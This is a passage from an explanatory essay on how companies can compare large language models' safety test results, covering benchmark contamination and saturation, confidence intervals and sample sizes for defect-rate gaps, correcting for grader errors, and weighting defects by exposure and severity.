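A test with more varied subjects shows a different pattern. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten safety policies and used software to generate 25 prompts designed to provoke violations of each one. The same software graded the responses. Removing 24 prompts whose responses it had graded inconsistently left 226 prompts and 4,520 responses. A person who checked 226 of those responses agreed with the software on 93%.

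The models' average safety scores, which are the percentage of safe responses, ran from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. In other words, their average defect rates ran from 13.8% to 47.6%. No model did best in all ten domains. These four show how much the results varied:

| Domain | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
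| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

The choice of model matters a lot for copyright and professional advice. In privacy and impersonation, even the best model failed more than half the time, so a company that cares about that domain will need to do more than switch models. The failure rate is high partly because the policy is strict. Contreras counts impersonation of public figures as a violation, but notes that developers may see it as satire. Scale AI, which also publishes a safety comparison, accepts that the definition of harm depends on a product's purpose and is likely to differ between companies.

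The scores for individual domains come from very few responses. Command R, last overall, scored 90.9% on misinformation, where 22 prompts remained, so it failed on only two. Contreras ran a statistical test on the models' overall averages and found some difference among the 20, but no pair of models differed significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons, which Contreras attributes to the small sample. The test also treats the very large differences between domains as random variation, which makes differences between models harder to detect. The results are weak support for ranking one model just above another, though they don't show that the models are equally safe. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the testing software, and so has an interest in showing that models fail and that buyers need to test them.

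### The case for starting with published results

The best argument for using published comparisons is that most buyers could not easily produce their own. AILuminate's official test uses 12,000 prompts per language, and the five tests in the first version of HELM Safety contain more than 98,000 items in total. To match either one, a company comparing three candidate models would have to collect and grade tens of thousands of responses, while looking up the published results takes almost no effort.

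A shared test also lets buyers compare models, which developers' own reports often don't. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey which found that only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. If one developer reports results for bias and another for jailbreaks, a buyer can't use those results to compare their models. HELM Safety runs the same tests on every model, and its published procedure can be repeated when a new version comes out.

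Comparisons like these also reliably reveal large differences. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok-4 scored 0.40. Chance can't explain a gap that large across several hundred prompts, and grader bias would have to be extreme to produce it. A company building a public chatbot would want a good explanation for the low score before choosing Grok-4.

Separate tests can also rank models similarly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1 score 0.91, 0.91 and 0.87 on HELM Safety, and 75.5%, 67.4% and 64.9% in Contreras's comparison. The two tests use different prompts and graders, yet both put DeepSeek R1 last and neither puts Llama ahead of Gemini. Three models are too few to prove much, but the agreement is some evidence that the tests are detecting a real difference.

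### Known prompts, easy tests and missing models

A developer can improve a model's score on a public test without making the model much safer. If the test prompts end up in the training data, the model may learn to handle those prompts and still fail on similar ones. MLCommons says it keeps its official prompts secret for this reason, and Contreras withheld most of his for the same reason. HarmBench, which Foundry's safety ranking depends on, is public. A buyer can't rule out that a model's score on a public test is inflated, though none of this establishes that any particular model's score is.

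Comparing a system's scores on AILuminate's two prompt sets is one way to check whether it was trained on benchmark prompts. One set is hidden, and the other has 12,000 public practice prompts per language. MLCommons balanced them so that a system should score similarly on both. A system with a violation rate of 2% on the practice prompts and 6% on the hidden ones would probably have been trained on the practice set. But because MLCommons doesn't release individual items from the official test, the broadband company can't see which prompts a model failed on or judge whether its customers would write anything similar.

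Tests also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish them. Kaiyom and colleagues saw early signs of this in 2024, and by late 2025 four of HELM Safety's five tests barely separated the six models above. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* now marks the test of that name as saturated too, using results from a later version of HELM Safety. A test can be too easy for the best models and still expose weaker ones, so the wide range of scores in November 2025 is consistent with saturation. A company can use a saturated test to rule out a bad candidate, but not to choose between two good ones.

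Harder prompts would help, but new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones. HarmBench scores already have this problem because publishers run the benchmark differently. Stanford AIMS notes that the original version wraps its requests in 16 attack methods and uses its own grader, while HELM Safety sends the requests directly and uses a different grader. Foundry also sends them directly but uses the original graders. A buyer shouldn't compare one model's HarmBench score on Foundry with another's in HELM Safety.

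Published comparisons may omit some of the models a company is considering. AILuminate's published English grades are for models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are of little use to a company choosing a new model in late 2026. Its French results omit models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. Foundry has no benchmark results for some models in its catalogue, and for others it shows results that the providers reported. Microsoft also says that it has not evaluated the models in the catalogue that Azure doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's, against its responsible AI standards.

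If a candidate has no published grade, the company can run AILuminate's practice test itself, using the public prompts and an open-source grader. MLCommons expects the results to be broadly similar to those of the official test. But the official test uses a different grader, so the company should run its other candidates through the practice test too.

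## When a difference between two defect rates is real

In the broadband company's table, Model A made unsupported statements in 5% of its responses, and Model C did so in 7%. This difference is of little use to the company unless Model A would probably do better again on different prompts of the same kind. The gap could be due to chance, or the grader could have been harsher on one model than on the other. Collecting more responses reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for a biased grader.

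### How much of the gap could be luck

Suppose the testers collected 600 responses from each model, so Model A had 30 defects and Model C had 42. Another 600 prompts would have produced slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates typically varies from one such sample to another:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two defect rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses. For Models A and C, the standard error is √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93)/600], or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, and intervals calculated this way contain the true gap for about 95% of samples. Here it runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. The two models could have the same true defect rate, but Model C's could also be more than four points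 higher, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rates are equal.

The company can avoid an inconclusive result like this by working out the sample size before it tests anything. By convention, testers often aim for 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, two equally good models will look different in only 5% of tests. At 80% power, a true gap of the assumed size will show up in 80% of them. If each model gets its own independent sample of prompts, the number of conversations per model is:

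n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table applies the formula to the broadband example and to two of the gaps that Magooda and colleagues found in their three-model comparison:

| Defect rates | Gap | Conversations needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Songs: 45.8% and 17.9% | 27.9 points | about 40 |
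| Unsupported statements: 5% and 7% | 2 points | about 2,200 |
| Hateful content: 14.4% and 13.2% | 1.2 points | about 13,000 |

Halving the gap between two defect rates roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to confirm it, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The difference in songs would be convincing even in a small test. Magooda and colleagues also remark that Model 3 had the lowest defect rates for harmful content. It did in their samples, but confirming that it produces hateful content less often than Model 2 would take more conversations per model than there are prompts in one language of AILuminate's official test.

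### Giving both models the same prompts

These figures assume that each model gets different prompts. If both models get the same ones, the testers can compare them prompt by prompt, which usually takes fewer prompts because some requests are hard for every model. Here is one way the 30 and 42 defects could overlap:

| | Model C: defect | Model C: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A: defect** | 24 | 6 |
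| **Model A: acceptable** | 18 | 552 |

The models' results differed on only 24 prompts, with Model B alone failing on 18 and Model A alone on 6. Both models failed on another 24 prompts and neither failed on the remaining 552, so those results don't favour either model. Pairing the results by prompt reduces the standard error of the gap from 1.4 points to 0.8, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes zero. With this much overlap in failures, the company would need about 780 prompts rather than 2,200. Pairing would not have helped if the models' failures had been unrelated, with only about two prompts in common.

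Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing the results a "free" reduction in error and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing requires each model's result on each prompt, which a buyer can't get for AILuminate's official test. It may help less in simulated conversations, because the simulated user's later messages depend on the model's replies.

Another source of noise is that a model can answer the same prompt well on one try and badly on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, a model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Repeating each prompt reduces this noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking each of a test's 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points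 to 7.5. Further repeats would help little, because they don't reduce the noise from the testers' choice of questions.

The company has to average the ten answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because asking 198 questions ten times doesn't produce 1,980 independent results. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier scores, because the company would then be measuring different behaviour from what its customers will see.

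### Prompts from the same template

Filling a few templates with many names and topics, as Microsoft does, makes a test look more precise than it is, because a model that fails one version of a template will probably fail others too.

Suppose 600 prompts come from 20 templates with 30 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 600 prompts give about as much information as 154 independent ones. At the same correlation, adding more versions of the 20 templates could never raise that number above 200, so the testers would do better to write new templates.

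Miller measured this effect on three public tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP has several questions about each passage, and accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large, so ignoring it is equivalent to overstating the number of questions about ninefold. The standard error almost doubled for MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and rose by only 10% for the reading test RACE-H.

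Rewording a prompt causes the same problem as translating it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, which keeps all the paraphrases of a question together. The paper also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 1 point should be between 1.7 and 2.5 points.

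The right width for the interval also depends on what the company wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the test includes only a sample of that population. NIST analysed results for 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the larger population. The broadband company needs the wider interval because its customers won't type the test prompts word for word.

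NIST's statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical arguments. But on the table task, they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions. A team whose results resemble those on the table task should add prompts, while one whose results resemble those on the logic task will gain more from repeating the prompts it has.

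### Comparing many categories

Safety tables usually have many rows, and each row is another chance for a difference to appear by luck. If two equally good models are compared on nine independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Adding models also adds comparisons. Contreras's 20 models form 190 pairs, so if all 20 were equally safe, about ten pairs would still appear to differ at that level.

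The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. For nine rows, each test would use 0.56% instead of 5%. The songs comparison would then need about 67 conversations per model instead of about 40, which is still easy to manage. For small gaps, the number of conversations needed can be impractically large.

A company can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing the rows that matter before it sees the results. The broadband company might name unsupported statements as the deciding row and use the rest only to check for anything alarming. If it instead picks the row with the largest gap after seeing all nine, its chance of mistaking random variation for a real difference is higher than 5%.

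### When the test finds no defects

An observed defect rate of 0% needs separate treatment because the standard error formula gives zero even though the true rate is still uncertain. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no defects in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no defects in 300 responses, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1%, the limit for AILuminate's top grade, takes about 3,000 responses without a defect.

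The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred clean answers about bills don't show how often the model fails on questions about cancellation, and if the 300 prompts came from ten templates, the true bound is higher than 1% even for bills. A clean result is also only weak evidence that a model is better than one with a few defects. If one model has no defects in 300 responses and another has three, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in four.

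### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe how often it is. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly passes. Together with the true defect rate, they determine the rate that the test will report on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

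The first part counts the defects that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. With a specificity of 98%, a model with no defects would have an observed rate of 2% on average. Two of the models in Magooda and colleagues' comparison had a rate of 1.1% for reproducing news. Unless GPT-4's specificity on news was above 98%, false alarms alone could account for all the defects it flagged in those two models. The 266-example check of GPT-4 covered only groundedness, so it didn't measure specificity on news.

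The same equation shows how large a gap an uneven grader can create. Suppose that two models both have a true defect rate of 5%, and the grader has a specificity of 99% on each. It catches 90% of the first model's defects, which are blunt, and only 60% of the second model's, which it finds harder to spot because they sit inside long, polite answers:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
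| True defect rate | 5% | 5% |
| Real defects caught | 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.6 × 5% = 3% |
| False alarms | 1% × 95% = 0.95% | 1% × 95% = 0.95% |
| Observed defect rate | 5.45% | 3.95% |

The second model looks safer by 1.5 points, although the two models are equally safe. A larger test would make this false difference more likely to pass a standard significance test, with an 80% chance at about 3,100 conversations per model.

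### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the company knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can rearrange the equation to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation for model graders. The correction gives (0.0545 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 5% for the first model above and (0.0395 − 0.01) ÷ 0.59 = 5% for the second. To find the sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some responses that the grader has also judged.

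In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers and compared its verdicts with the human votes for six models. The correction brought the estimates closer to the human result for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

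Intervals that wide don't help in choosing between a model with a 5% defect rate and one with a 7% rate. The width comes largely from uncertainty about the grader's error rates, which are estimated from a sample of responses that people have labelled. Having the grader judge a million responses doesn't reduce that uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled responses, however large the test is.

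When a reported defect rate is low, uncertainty about the grader's false-alarm rate can be a serious problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different peer reviews were similar. Against human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. That is good performance, but 91 out of 94 is compatible with a specificity (the share of dissimilar pairs recognised) of anything from about 91% to 99%. If a defect grader had the same record and reported a defect rate of 5.45%, the corrected rate would be about 5% at the top of that range. At the bottom it would be negative, which is impossible, so the reported defects could all be false alarms. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 acceptable responses with no false alarms to show that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 1%.

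Sometimes it would be better to skip the correction and have people count defects directly. Lee and colleagues work out which method gives a more precise estimate from a fixed number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. When defects are rare, the grader has to be very accurate. At a true defect rate of 5%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both before using the labels to calibrate it on a random sample gave a more precise estimate than counting directly.

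### Why each model needs its own check

Measuring the grader's error rates once and applying them to every candidate can widen a false gap between models. For the two invented models, using an average sensitivity of 75% gives corrected rates of 6% and 4%, which increases the false gap from 1.5 points to 2.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more severe case in real data. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, answered questions from the biology part of a public benchmark, and two larger models graded the answers without being reliable at it. Gemma 3 was in fact more accurate by 4.8 points. These were the estimates of its lead, in percentage points:

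| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error larger. In all four of those results, the 95% interval excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt them. Correcting each model separately with the same formula produced intervals about 100 points wide or more. A different method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine the estimate, giving them less weight when the grader is less accurate. Its estimates put the better model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

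The grader's quality was an early warning. Fiedler summarises it as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 also did far worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, though Google makes both Gemmas, so a buyer can't assume a grader will be lenient towards its own family.

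But a comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. In mathematics, where the two models were almost exactly level, both graders did better, and neither was clearly better at grading one model than the other. Their raw verdicts still put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler's experiment tested right and wrong answers rather than safety defects, and the graders were weak, so errors of this size may be unusual. It still shows why a gap of one or two points needs human labels for both models.

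The responses that people label also have to resemble the ones in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if a grader makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen content, measuring its error rates on a convenient sample will give the wrong correction. If the grader reports no defects, the correction has nothing to adjust. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader of customer transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and reported a rate of 0% for one batch. The paper concludes that such a result can't put any limit on the true rate unless people check some of the conversations themselves.

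### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on these problems. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmark tests, and to analysing and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, says that good practice should also help people who buy AI systems. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells testers to use the same scoring rules and graders for every model, check graders for bias, compare the graders' verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, and calculate whether a test has enough items.

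This is sound advice, but the Network's guide excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, which is what a defect rate measures. It mainly covers tests of ability, which often have an answer key. A company that applies the guide to defect rates therefore has to define a defect and supply the human labels itself. NIST still lists how to validate model graders as an open question.

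### Comparing models without human labels

Some companies will have no labels and no suitable benchmark. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between models for giving guidance in Norwegian. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, works much like Microsoft's. A simulated user talks to the model, and a grader rates each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool converts the average rating to a score out of 100, where higher is safer.

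Since they have no human labels, they can't measure sensitivity or specificity. They run three other checks instead:

1. **Can the test detect a known difference?** They compared models with copies that had been altered to stop them refusing requests. With the two larger graders and simulated users, a randomly chosen run of the original outscored a run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time.
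2. **Do the scores depend mainly on the candidate?** On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the choice of candidate had an effect of 0.52, the simulated user 0.28, and the grader 0.25.
3. **Do repeated runs agree?** For the unaltered models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away.

The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the nine runs were among the ten. With any ten numbers, leaving one out moves the average by a ninth of that number's distance from it, and 8.3 ÷ 9 is about 0.9. If single runs vary by this much, the average of ten will typically be nearly 3 points from the average over unlimited runs, so a gap of 2 points between two candidates would be little evidence of a real difference.

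The choice of grader mattered most for severe failures. The smallest grader passed or played down 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as serious, compared with about 10% for the two larger ones. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings 4% of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people, so a mistake that GPT-5 shares with the other graders would not show up.

Gautam and colleagues argue that graders' disagreements largely cancel out when the result is a gap between two models, because a harsh grader is harsh on both. Fiedler's biology results show that this can fail badly, and Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much of the disagreement was about overall harshness rather than which model was better. They found the simulated user's effect harder to discount, because using GPT-5 in that role pushed the scores of all the safe models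 so low that the differences between them almost disappeared.

They then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with ten runs each. Borealis scored higher at all four sizes, by 0.8, 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points from smallest to largest. The scores of the larger Borealis models varied by 4 to 5 points from run to run. If Gemma's varied similarly, the gap between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the 0.8-point gap but probably not the 6.0-point gap. That calculation covers only repeated runs of the same 36 scenarios, and the uncertainty would be greater for new ones.

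Even the clear differences didn't hold for every kind of request. In the scenarios about language, Borealis had more of the most severe failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. Across all the scenarios, the largest Borealis model failed severely in 15.3% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the largest Gemma. An agency could reasonably conclude that Borealis was safer than Gemma on this test and still decide that neither was ready for the public.

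## From failures on a test to expected harm in a product

Even a well-established difference between two models applies only to prompts like those in the test. A defect rate estimates a conditional probability, the chance of a defect given a certain kind of prompt. Model A's 18% defect rate for song lyrics, for example, doesn't measure how often the broadband company's customers will ask for lyrics.

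An overall rate has the same limitation because it is an average, and the testers' mix of prompts sets the weights. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each of its twelve hazards, so each hazard has equal weight in an overall violation rate, however rarely a particular company's customers would raise it. To estimate harm in a product, the company has to replace the testers' mix with its own and decide how much each kind of defect matters:

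expected harm = sum over categories of (exposure × defect rate × severity)

Exposure and the defect rate have to use the same unit. If the rate is per response and the company counts exposure in conversations of six responses each, it could underestimate the number of defects by a factor of six.

### An estimate for the broadband assistant

Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month. The company guesses that one in ten contains a question as awkward as those in the test for unsupported statements, that 40 customers will try to provoke hateful or violent content, and that four will ask for lyrics. It also guesses the average cost of each kind of defect, to itself and its customers together. With the defect rates from the original table, the estimate looks like this:

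| Category | Requests a month | Cost per defect | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 4,000 | £5 | 200 defects, £1,000 | 280 defects, £1,400 |
| Hateful or violent content | 40 | £50 | 0.8 defects, £40 | 0.4 defects, £20 |
| Song lyrics | 4 | £20 | 0.72 defects, £14 | 0.24 defects, £5 |
| Total | | | £1,054 | £1,425 |

Model A has the higher defect rate in two of the three categories but the lower expected harm, because nearly all the harm comes from the category in which it does better. Model C would have the lower expected harm if a hateful or violent reply cost more than about £980 on average, which is possible if screenshots tend to reach the newspapers.

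The £5 estimate needs more care than the other guesses because it averages errors with very different costs. If one unsupported statement in a hundred costs a customer £500 and the rest cost nothing, the average is £5. But if two in a hundred of Model A's unsupported statements cost £500, its average would be £10, the first row would come to £2,000, and Model C would be the better choice. The company could avoid this problem by giving statements about cancellation rights their own category, with their own defect rate and severity.

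### What most benchmarks leave out

Published tests usually supply only the defect rate. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% used the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. They also found that 68% of the benchmarks tested isolated turns, although many products involve longer conversations.

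Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks when further ones revealed no new patterns, so the 210 are not a random sample. Some of the 210 also test facial recognition rather than language models. Microsoft's tools are among the exceptions, because they include a severity scale and simulated conversations. Still, a buyer who uses a published safety benchmark will probably have to supply the exposure and severity figures.

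A severity scale doesn't supply the weights by itself, because a score of 3 is not necessarily three times as bad as a score of 1. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They used experts' judgments to convert levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 of a clinical scale to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. With those weights, twelve failures at level 1 add up to 1.2, which is less than the 2 for two failures at level 3. The raw scores would add up to 12 and 6, which reverses the order.

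For the same benchmark's scenarios about suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although 12.5% of each model's responses fell below their standard for a good one. A buyer could easily misread this comparison, because the difference comes from the number of users. They put ChatGPT's share of the relevant teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Dividing their harm estimates by their estimated numbers of interactions gives a figure about a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5.

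The 14-fold difference could help a public health agency decide which company to contact first. But a company choosing between the two models would have the same users whichever it picked, so it should use the same exposure figures for both.

### How the product can reverse the ranking

Microsoft's 2023 comparison of three unnamed models shows how much the mix of requests matters. Model 1 had a defect rate of 45.8% for songs, 2.75% for books and 9.6% for news. The rates for Model 2 were 17.9%, 5.5% and 1.1%. Imagine two products, a study aid for novels and an app for music fans, whose users ask for protected material in the same way as Microsoft's simulated users:

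| Product | Book requests | Song requests | News requests | Model 1 defects | Model 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study aid | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,104 | 1,290 |
| Music app | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 9,284 | 3,646 |

For the study aid, Model 1 would produce 1,104 defects (550 from books, 458 from songs and 96 from news), and Model 2 would produce 1,290 (1,100, 179 and 11). Model 1 is therefore the better choice for the study aid, while Model 2 is much better for the music app. With 1,000 song requests and 1,000 news requests, the two models would produce the same number of defects at about 13,200 book requests.

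Weighting failures by severity can reverse the result again. The totals for the study aid count a copied lyric and a copied passage from a novel equally. If the company thinks a copied lyric is more than about 1.7 times as bad, perhaps because music publishers are quicker to sue, Model 2 is the better choice even for the study aid.

These reversals are possible because each model does better than the other in at least one category. If one model has the lower rate in every category that matters, it will have the lower total for any mix of requests. Model 3 comes close to this against Model 2, with a lower or equal rate in eight of the nine tests. The exception is leaked guidelines, so a company with nothing confidential in its instructions could prefer Model 3 without estimating exposure, provided that the small differences were real. It is useful to check for this before working out exposure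 figures.

But each category can also mix different kinds of prompts. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing", for example, can fall into quite different groups, such as planning an attack and writing a story about one. If Model 1 copies only famous novels and Model 2 copies only obscure ones, which model does better in the books category will depend on what the students are reading. Splitting the category would reveal this, but each part would have fewer test responses, so its rate would be less precise.

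The rates from Magooda and colleagues are only relative, so the totals for these two products are not forecasts. Most students who ask about a novel want help with an essay rather than a copy of the text. If one book request in fifty resembled Microsoft's prompts, and the model copied nothing in response to the rest, the study aid's 20,000 book requests would count as 400, and Model 2 would have the lower total.

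### Borrowing exposure from real conversations

A company that hasn't launched its product may have no record of what its users will ask. Yu and colleagues suggest using records of how people talk to other chatbots:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They take the refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the shares from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They apply the formula to 20 models from 2024 and earlier. Here are the results for two of them, recalculated from the paper's figures:

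| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Claude 3 Opus: refusal rate | Llama 3 8B: refusal rate | Claude 3 Opus: unrefused per million queries | Llama 3 8B: unrefused per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 11 | 50 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 126 | 249 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 1,359 | 1,635 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 18,502 | 11,741 |
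| Total | | | | 19,998 | 13,675 |

Claude 3 Opus refused more often in three of the four categories, yet its total is 46% higher. Sexual content is so much more common in WildChat than the other categories that it accounts for most of both totals.

The totals give every unrefused request the same weight, which few companies would want. Llama 3 8B fails to refuse 39 more self-harm requests per million than Claude 3 Opus. If the other three categories keep equal weights, a self-harm failure would have to be about 160 times as bad as one involving sexual content for Claude 3 Opus to have the lower weighted total. A company might well accept even that ratio if the sexual content was mostly fiction written for adults.

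The figures in the paper's appendix are better to use than those in its main text. The main text lists violence and extremism as Claude 3 Haiku's largest exposure, at about 1.15% of queries. The appendix gives that figure for sexual content, and only this version matches the formula (19.4% unrefused × 5.93% of queries = 1.15%).

The calculation's inputs have several weaknesses. Not every non-refusal is a defect, as the pizza-powered Tesla example showed. The requests in AIR 2024 may also be more severe than the WildChat queries with the same label. If WildChat's sexual content is mostly mild, a model's refusal rate on AIR 2024 poorly predicts how it would respond to those queries. And WildChat's users were using a general chatbot, so the broadband company would do better to use its own old chat logs or call-centre records, even if it had few of them.

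Yu and colleagues also recommend adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load, which is sensible when so many parts of the estimate are uncertain. But their suggestion to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment is hard to reconcile with their own calibration. Claude 3 Opus failed to refuse 31% of the sexual requests in the test, but the calibrated figure is less than 2% of all queries. It would be even lower for a product whose users rarely raise the subject.

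### Putting a price on copyright failures

In their most ambitious example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They call it a Fermi estimate, meaning a rough calculation that multiplies several approximate factors. It works like this:

| Factor | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.6 million | 3.6 million queries |
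| Share that are jailbreak attempts seeking copyrighted material | 1% | 36,000 attempts |
| Share of those attempts on which the model fails | 0.6% | 216 failures |
| Share of failures that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% | 0.43 claims |
| Damages per claim | $31,591 | about $13,600 |

Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten and get about $10,000 a year. The unrounded factors give about $13,600, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind. Both figures are averages over many years. With an average of 0.43 independent claims a year, the platform would face no claims in about 65% of years and pay far more than the average cost in some of the others.

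The damages figure is a more serious problem. The $31,591 is the centre of a distribution on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the arithmetic mean. For example, awards of $3,000, $30,000 and $300,000 have a logarithmic centre of $30,000 but an arithmetic mean of $111,000. The difference grows as the awards vary more.

Yu and colleagues give enough information to estimate how far the arithmetic mean of damages lies above the centre. They put damages two standard deviations above the centre, on the logarithmic scale, at about $2.9 million, which is 92 times the centre. One standard deviation, σ, is then ln(92) ÷ 2, or about 2.26. If the damages follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale), their arithmetic mean is the centre multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about 13 times the centre, or $400,000. This raises the expected cost from $13,600 to about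 $175,000 a year. The new figure isn't reliable either, because it depends heavily on a few enormous awards, but it shows that the original estimate could be too low by a factor of ten or more.

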